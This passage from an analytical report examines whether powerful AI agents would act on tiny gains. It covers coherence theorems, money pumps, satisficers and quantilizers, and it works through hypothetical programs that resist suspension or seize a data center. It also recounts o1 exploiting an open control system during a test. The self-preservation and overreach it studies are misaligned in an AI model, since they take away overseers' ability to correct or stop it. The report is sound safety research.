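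Another commenter hoped that the curse would affect a superintelligence less than it affects people. A third expected it to be about as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes a similar point, that such agents have to rely on models that fit inside that world. Because the curse is a predictable error, a superintelligence could correct for it as well as anyone, but it would still make random errors.

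### What finding out costs

The theorem-proving program could reduce its errors by thinking for longer. Suppose it estimates each plan's chance of success by simulating the plan n times and counting the successes. If the true chance is about 0.9, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.3/√n. To pick the better of two plans 98.3 percent of the time, the program needs that standard deviation to be a third of the margin m between their chances, which takes 0.81/m² simulations of each plan. When the margin is one in a million, that is 810 billion simulations per plan, and a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

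Simulations take time that the program could spend looking for the proof. Suppose each one lowers its chance of success by one part in 10¹⁸. Without any simulations, the program would pick the better plan half the time, so finding out is worth at most a little under half the margin. The figures below are in millionths:

| True margin | Simulations of both plans | Cost of the simulations | Expected benefit |
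|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 billion | 0.016 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 billion billion | 1.6 million | 0.00048 |

The check is well worth doing when the margin is ten in a million, but not when it is one in a million. For a margin of one in a billion, it would use up more than the program's whole chance of finding a proof. The program could run fewer simulations, but its choice would then be closer to a coin toss. Simulating both plans with the same random events would take less computation, because the shared errors would cancel, but the check would still not be worthwhile for a small enough margin.

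A maximizer that leaves such a margin unexamined is still maximizing expected utility. Running the simulations before choosing is itself a plan with an expected utility, which here is lower than that of choosing at once. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) takes a similar view of human thought, studying it as the best use of limited computing resources. Omohundro also said in his Memphis talk that a self-improving AI would remove its irrationalities if doing so was "not too expensive in terms of resources".

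Bostrom gives a standard measure of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. Bostrom also describes agents that have reason to stay ignorant or even to simplify themselves. An agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, correcting its beliefs may not be worth the effort. An agent might even delete part of its utility function if that part was likely to be worth less than the resources needed to store it. It would then no longer respond to gains that mattered only to the deleted part. A maximizer can thus choose to become unable to notice some tiny gains because they are worth less than the effort of watching for them.

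### For every margin, or for all margins at once

Two different claims can hide behind the words "a sufficiently powerful maximizer acts on any gain, however small":

- **The weak claim:** for every margin, there is some level of power at which an agent reliably acts on it.
- **The strong claim:** there is some level of power at which an agent reliably acts on every margin.

The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some". For any difference in weight, an engineer might build scales fine enough to show it. But no single set of scales can show every difference, because two objects can always differ by less than its limit.

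Like a scale, an agent with random errors has some error s at any given level of power, however small. If one option is better than another by only a hundredth of s and the errors are independent, the agent has a 50.3 percent chance of choosing correctly, so the strong claim is false of that agent. Correlation between the errors changes how small the margin must be to have this effect, but some margin is small enough unless the errors cancel completely. If we fix the margin first, we can choose an agent whose error is a third of it, and that agent will choose correctly 98 percent of the time if it meets the other three requirements.

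The strong claim is true of an agent that makes no errors and uses no time or resources to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing a superintelligent paperclip maximizer as a machine that foresees the result of each possible output and produces the output that leads to the most paperclips. This picture helps keep people from imagining a brooding mind, but it doesn't imply that a real machine would detect a margin of one in 10³⁰.

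Even the weak claim depends on assumptions that may fail. More simulations reduce the random error in an estimate, but they don't correct a simulation that leaves out something important. Physics may also limit how much any agent can compute, in which case some margins would be too small for any agent to detect. So for finite agents the argument supports the weak claim at most.

Omohundro writes that agents that start out weak will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motivations. If so, an agent's current power hardly matters, because it will grow to whatever level the agent needs. But each increase in power is itself an instrumental gain, and the agent must be able to detect it with the abilities it has at the time. An agent that can detect a gain of one in a hundred will take it, and may then be able to detect smaller ones, but an agent that sees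 no worthwhile first step stays at its current level of power.

### Large gains need less power

Defenders of the argument can answer that none of this matters much, because the gains from survival and resources are seldom tiny. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, could play no more games if it were switched off. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the operators will shut down the theorem-proving program for good, and the program can prevent this without giving anything up. The margin is then 0.09, and with an error of 0.03 the program chooses correctly 98 percent of the time. It therefore doesn't need extraordinary precision, and the argument doesn't depend on a claim about tiny gains.

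The reply is good, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. If an agent can detect any margin, the premise requires only that some plan have a positive one. But if the agent can detect only margins above one in a hundred, some plan must beat every alternative by more than that after its drawbacks and risks are counted. The fact that resources are useful doesn't show that any plan does.

Power affects the size of the margin too. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, since its choice depends on how much it expects from conflict compared with cooperation. Suppose that cooperating gives the program a 0.9 chance of a proof, while trying to seize a data center makes a proof certain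 if it succeeds and impossible if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its net margin over cooperating is q − 0.9. That is −0.4 at q = 0.5 and 0.09 at q = 0.99. The margin is within a thousandth of zero only when q lies between 0.899 and 0.901. An AI that was steadily becoming more capable would pass through this range quickly, and its ability to detect tiny margins would matter only during that time.

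In other examples the gain is tiny however powerful the agent is. Russell's coffee robot removes a one-in-a-billion threat, but the toy model gives it the exact probabilities. The program that faces an afternoon's suspension has to estimate its gain. If it has learned that resisting usually backfires, as in the earlier example, it resists only when the estimated gain exceeds 2 in 10,000. The true gain is one in a million, so estimation errors lead it to resist about 2 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if it trusted its raw estimates.

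## Whether a powerful agent must be a maximizer

An agent that can detect a tiny gain will reliably act on it only if it always takes the best option, as the first premise assumes. People, companies and governments plainly don't. The usual defense of the premise is that a capable machine would learn to do so, because any other way of choosing sometimes makes an agent give up something it values for nothing.

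### Around the circle for three dollars

In the Memphis talk, Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this traveler is in Chicago and will pay a dollar for any move to a preferred city. The traveler pays a dollar to go to New York, another to go to Memphis, and a third to return to Chicago. The traveler is then three dollars poorer and will repeat the trip until the money runs out.

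An expected-utility maximizer can't fall into this money pump, because it would have to assign Memphis a higher utility than New York, New York a higher utility than Chicago, and Chicago a higher utility than Memphis, which is impossible.

Omohundro thinks competition tends to remove such weaknesses. Traders look for other people's inconsistencies and take their money, and natural selection favors animals that exploit their rivals' mistakes. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness in advance, and would have a reason to fix each one that didn't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro expects the limit of this process to be a rational economic agent, which would act on every gain it could detect. He bases this on a theorem that, as he puts it, any agent must behave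 as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to exploitation.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any such theorem exists. Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the theorems that these writers cite:

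| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences meet certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Silent about losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Constrain beliefs, not preferences |
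| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Silent about losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

To show that an agent that avoids losses must maximize expected utility, one has to show for each axiom that breaking it leads to losses. Omohundro tried to do this in a 2007 paper, but Thornley finds that it overlooks completeness and continuity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for the axioms. Its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they also need a good argument for completeness itself.

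A commenter answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can make money by leading it through a series of moves back to where it started. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences like the traveler's. The proof also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move can compare every pair of worlds.

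The two eventually agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or merely left an assumption unstated. The commenter thought that coherence alone can't establish the case for AI risk, and that one must also argue that the AI will have goals.

In the known money pump against incomplete preferences, described earlier, an agent with a preferential gap swaps A+ for B and then B for A. Thornley proposes a general policy that defeats it, under which the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Following this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down X and now had to refuse Y, because Y is worse than X, and take Z instead, although it likes Z less than Y. Then Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that looks ahead would have known that every option after X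 was worse and wouldn't have turned X down.

### Losing a thousandth, but not everything

Thornley's policy also helps an agent that ignores small differences. Suppose the theorem-proving program disregards any difference of less than 0.001 in its chance of a proof, and someone offers it a thousand changes that each lower that chance by 0.0009. Without the policy, it may accept them all, and its chance of a proof would fall from 0.9 to zero.

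The program can avoid ruin from many small losses without becoming a maximizer. After it accepts the first change, its chance is 0.8991. The second would reduce this to 0.8982, which is 0.0018 below the 0.9 it turned down, so under Thornley's policy it refuses. Its total loss stays at 0.0009. It can also judge a thousand small gains as a single plan and take them all if the total is large enough.

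The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent a reason to keep a running total of its losses, but hardly any reason to act on an isolated gain of one in a million, such as the program's gain from resisting an afternoon's suspension. If the program passes up that gain, it loses one in a million, and the loss doesn't grow.

Omohundro's argument also becomes circular when the gains are tiny. He expects an agent to repair a flaw because repairing it is a gain. If the flaw is a habit of ignoring tiny gains, and repairing it would gain the agent only a tiny amount, the agent will repair it only if it already acts on tiny gains. The argument works again when the missed gains add up to something the agent would notice.

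### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument about AI systems roughly as capable as people into three claims and rejects all three: that breaking any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that such systems will not be exploitable, and that knowing they maximize expected utility would help us predict what they do.

The first claim is false for the continuity axiom. An agent might refuse to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, for the sake of a better outcome. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of the disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be foolish, but the penny does reduce the risk, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales gives the example of an AI that assigns infinite badness to infinitely many people suffering. Such an agent isn't an ordinary expected-utility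 maximizer, but it is *more* sensitive to tiny probabilities than one. So giving up an axiom won't necessarily make an agent overlook small things.

Against the second claim, Bales points out that some institutions survive fierce competition while remaining exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but if the board decides by majority vote, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because nobody manages to exploit this cycle or because voting has other benefits.

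Being immune to money pumps benefits an agent only if someone would otherwise use one against it. That person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Someone determined to take advantage of an AI could also lie to it, threaten it or know more than it does about the stock market, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from any of these.

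Consistency also has drawbacks. The effort of making a system consistent could go toward other improvements, such as teaching it about finance. Exact maximization can take an impractical amount of computation. Another problem arises when an AI with circular preferences designs its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI considers a change for the worse.

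Bales thinks the drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits, but allows that exploitation may still push advanced systems *towards* maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. Grace (2021) takes a similar position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which defends the coherence arguments against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Tarsney assumes maximization throughout but, like Bales, doubts that exploitation justifies the assumption.

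A push toward maximizing expected utility is enough to support many worries about AI. An agent that roughly maximizes will resist a shutdown that would halve its chance of success. But the push weakens as the stakes shrink, so it can't be relied on to produce an agent that acts on a gain of one part in a billion.

### Everyone maximizes something

Bales rejects the third claim because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Suppose someone trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. This seems to be the traveler's mistake, but perhaps the person likes a banana more than an apple at noon, a carrot more than a banana at one o'clock, and an apple more than a carrot at two. In that case, they got what they wanted every time. Any agent's behavior is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the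 agent did and 0 to doing anything else.

If we may choose the utility function after seeing what an agent does, we can't use the first premise to predict its behavior. The theorem-proving program that resists suspension for a gain of one in a million may be a maximizer, but so may a program that accepts suspension, if its utility function puts a little weight on accepting.

The premise rules out some behavior once we limit what the utility function can distinguish. In Tarsney's framework, utilities attach only to final outcomes, and a single utility function must fit the agent's choices in every possible decision tree. If final outcomes are just combinations of fruit and money, and more money is better, no such function fits the choices of the apple buyer, who ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a similar restriction.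 Its agent moves through a world in which every action has one certain result, and values attach only to the state of the world at some final time.

These restrictions make the premise informative, but they need their own defense. Money pump arguments can't show that a machine cares only about outcomes. It might also care about how it reaches them, as Gallow allows, and a small dislike of defying its operators would reverse the program's choice. Bales suggests two ways to find better-founded restrictions. We could study what present training methods produce, assuming that future systems will be developed from them, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. A utility function that gave one point for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would be simple, and it would give an agent a use for almost unlimited resources.

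Bales then wonders whether the argument still needs the formalism at that stage. If we knew that an AI wanted to win as many chess games as possible and was reasonably good at getting what it wanted, we would already have most of the reason to worry about it. I would make an exception for the tiny gains this report is about. An agent that is only reasonably good at getting what it wants might pass up a gain of one in a billion, so here it matters whether the agent is exactly a maximizer.

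### Fighting for every pawn

Another defense of the first premise starts from how companies build AI systems. In the thread about sunlight that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished, Yudkowsky recalls a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers asked the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, but a fault kept the software from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the secret.

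Yudkowsky attributes o1's success in getting past a broken test to its training. OpenAI trained it on difficult questions and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers, which he says taught it to notice errors, go back and look for other routes. He makes a similar point about the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn. One could build a version that gave away a pawn or two when it was sure of winning, but it would not be simpler. He also expects a company that has built an easygoing machine to go on to build a more profitable machine that tries harder.

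This is good evidence that training produces persistence, and AI agents have since become far more persistent than o1 was. But a persistent agent need not be a maximizer, because it can keep searching for a solution and then accept the first one that works. In this case, o1 would have failed its whole task without the secret, and any way of getting it would have been enough.

### Good enough

An agent that accepts the first thing that works is close to a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, its expected number is nine, so it neither makes more nor counts the ones it has.

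This satisficer differs from a maximizer whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips, the kind of agent that keeps recounting. A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrates the difference with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the satisficer may accept the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The maximizer with capped utility would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

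Whether a satisficer passes over a small gain depends on its threshold. Suppose the theorem-proving program has a 0.900000 chance of finding a proof if it complies with a suspension and a 0.900001 chance if it resists. With a threshold of 0.85, both options are acceptable, so the program has no need to resist. With a threshold of 0.9000005, only resisting is acceptable, and the program resists as firmly as a maximizer would. If the threshold is higher than anything the program can achieve, no option is acceptable. The natural fix is to have the program do as well as it can, which makes it a maximizer.

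Even with a low threshold, a satisficing rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Seizing a data center and carrying on with the search may both meet the threshold. A safe satisficer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among acceptable options.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a rule in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced before its publication in 2016. The rule starts from a probability distribution over actions, one that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. A *quantilizer* ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

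Suppose the theorem-proving program's trusted distribution comes from the plans that a human researcher in its place might choose:

| Plan | Trusted probability | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Seize a data center | 0.001 | 0.950 |
| Rewrite the search code | 0.150 | 0.902 |
| Arrange for a second computer | 0.049 | 0.901 |
| Carry on searching | 0.800 | 0.900 |

A maximizer seizes the data center. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth of the base distribution, which is made up of the 0.001 probability of seizing the data center and 0.099 of the 0.150 probability of rewriting its code. It therefore seizes the data center with probability 0.001/0.1, or 1 percent, and otherwise rewrites its code.

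The bound on harm follows in two steps. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action outside it has Q(a) = 0, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, which is at most D(a)/q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

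Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a).

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. The designers don't need to know h for this bound to hold, so it covers kinds of harm they never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

The choice of q sets how much safety the program gives up for performance:

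| q | Chance of seizing the data center | Overall chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the trusted distribution) | 0.1% | 0.9004 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.9025 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.9068 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.9500 |

A quantilizer can still respond to tiny gains. If the seizure beat rewriting the code by only a billionth, it would rank first, and the 0.1-quantilizer would choose it 1 percent of the time. If the seizure were a billionth worse, rewriting the code would fill the whole top tenth, and the quantilizer would never choose the seizure. In this example, that tiny difference changes the probability of seizure by one percentage point for the quantilizer and by 100 for a maximizer.

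The guarantee limits only how many times more likely a harm can become, so it offers little protection if the trusted distribution is already dangerous or q is very small. It also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a sequence of ten steps does great harm, though no single step does, and has a trusted probability of one in a trillion. A program that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step can make that sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, raising its probability to as much as 1 percent. Applying the quantilizer once to whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but the program then selects much less strongly at each step.

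Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the effects the designers failed to measure being mostly harmful. Suppose some trusted actions do great unmeasured harm and others do equally great unmeasured good, so that they cancel on average. A quantilizer might pick the harmful ones ten times as often as the trusted distribution does and never pick the good ones. Carey proves that if unmeasured benefits can be unlimited, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

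Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the designers wanted it to hop. A system trained to maximize the points leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizers by the designers' true standard in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

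*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that safety researchers should put considerably more effort into agents that don't maximize any objective function.

### A lazy agent with a diligent servant

Armstrong objects that a satisficer may not stay one. A maximizer does at least as well by its goal as a satisficer with the same goal and abilities, since it always makes the better decision. So if a satisficer can reach its threshold by some strategy, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong thinks this is easier when the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple. He allows an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.

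Yudkowsky writes in *Reflective stability* that a satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but "may also approve of building an expected utility maximizer", because it expects the result to be good enough. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, builds only other paperclip maximizers. In the thread about sunlight, he compares the satisficer to a lazy person who could have hard-working genies as servants. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even someone who doesn't much mind work might find building such a servant "about as easy" as doing the job.

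The words "may" and "about as easy" matter. A satisficer is permitted to build a maximizer if that reaches the threshold, but it is equally permitted to do the job itself if that also reaches the threshold, and nothing in the rule favors the maximizer. The claim in Armstrong's title, that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, is stronger than his inequality supports. One commenter asked why an already satisfied agent would bother to change.

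Another commenter gave an example where the satisficer must change. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she will take the nine, so her expected payoff before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected payoff of exactly 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

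Sally's case depends on two features. Her threshold equals the highest expected utility available in the game, so only the best plan satisfies her. With a threshold of 8.5, she would stay as she is. She also applies her rule to each move separately. If she judged whole plans, she could decide at the start to refuse the nine and stick to that decision, without changing what kind of agent she is.

The best reply to all this is that permission to build a maximizer is dangerous when an agent has it permanently. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among acceptable options and has a one in 10,000 chance of building a maximizer each time it makes a decision. The chance that it has built one is 63 percent after 10,000 decisions and over 99 percent after 50,000. The step is also hard to undo, because a maximizer would hardly ever build a satisficer and has a reason to prevent anyone from turning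 it back into one. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a machine that reproduced itself to make paperclips could also be very dangerous without being a maximizer.

This reply works against a satisficer that picks carelessly, but a quantilizer can resist it. MIRI notes that building a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the chance of building a maximizer is one in a billion per decision under the trusted distribution, it is at most one in 100 million for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 1 percent over a million decisions. The chance stays this low only if building a maximizer is very rare under the trusted distribution. A distribution that imitated AI engineers would be a poor choice, because they build powerful AI systems for a living.

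The article on laziness also predicts, though no calculation can settle it, that training could produce only a surface layer of laziness, which would wear off as the AI became able to cure cancer and modify itself. The main reason given is that pushing the world in one direction seems a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little, but not too hard, and not building anything that pushes harder. The article presents this as a recurring lesson of past research but gives no measurement. This is a reason to doubt that a restrained agent would stay restrained, but a weaker reason to think it would become sensitive to gains of one in a billion.

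### What language models do

Researchers can test the first premise on existing systems. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The larger models were more consistent. They had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function described their preferences better. On open-ended questions, the largest chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 percent of cases.

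A maximizer would choose the outcome with the higher utility every time, at least if the fitted utilities were right. The fitting method also doesn't assume maximization. Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve, not a fixed number, so the chance of preferring one outcome to another rises smoothly with the first outcome's lead. An outcome that leads by one billionth of the curve's width has about a 50.00000004 percent chance of being chosen under this model, much as in Buchanan and Foster's formula.

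Another objection to the method is that a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. A model that splits its answers evenly might be exactly indifferent, have a preferential gap, or be responding to the order of the options. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, experimenters would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changed.

The 2026 experiments described earlier support this worry. Some of Cullen and colleagues' first figures were partly due to the order of the options, and a plainly worse third portfolio influenced the choices of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested. Unlike a maximizer, Cullen and colleagues' models were also less likely to pay for a longer run when it gained them less.

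Models seem to come closer to maximizing when they reason before answering, as they did in Tak and colleagues' test, and Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that larger models also come closer. We can't infer from either trend how small a difference a future model would act on, and none of these experiments offered gains anywhere near as small as one in a million.
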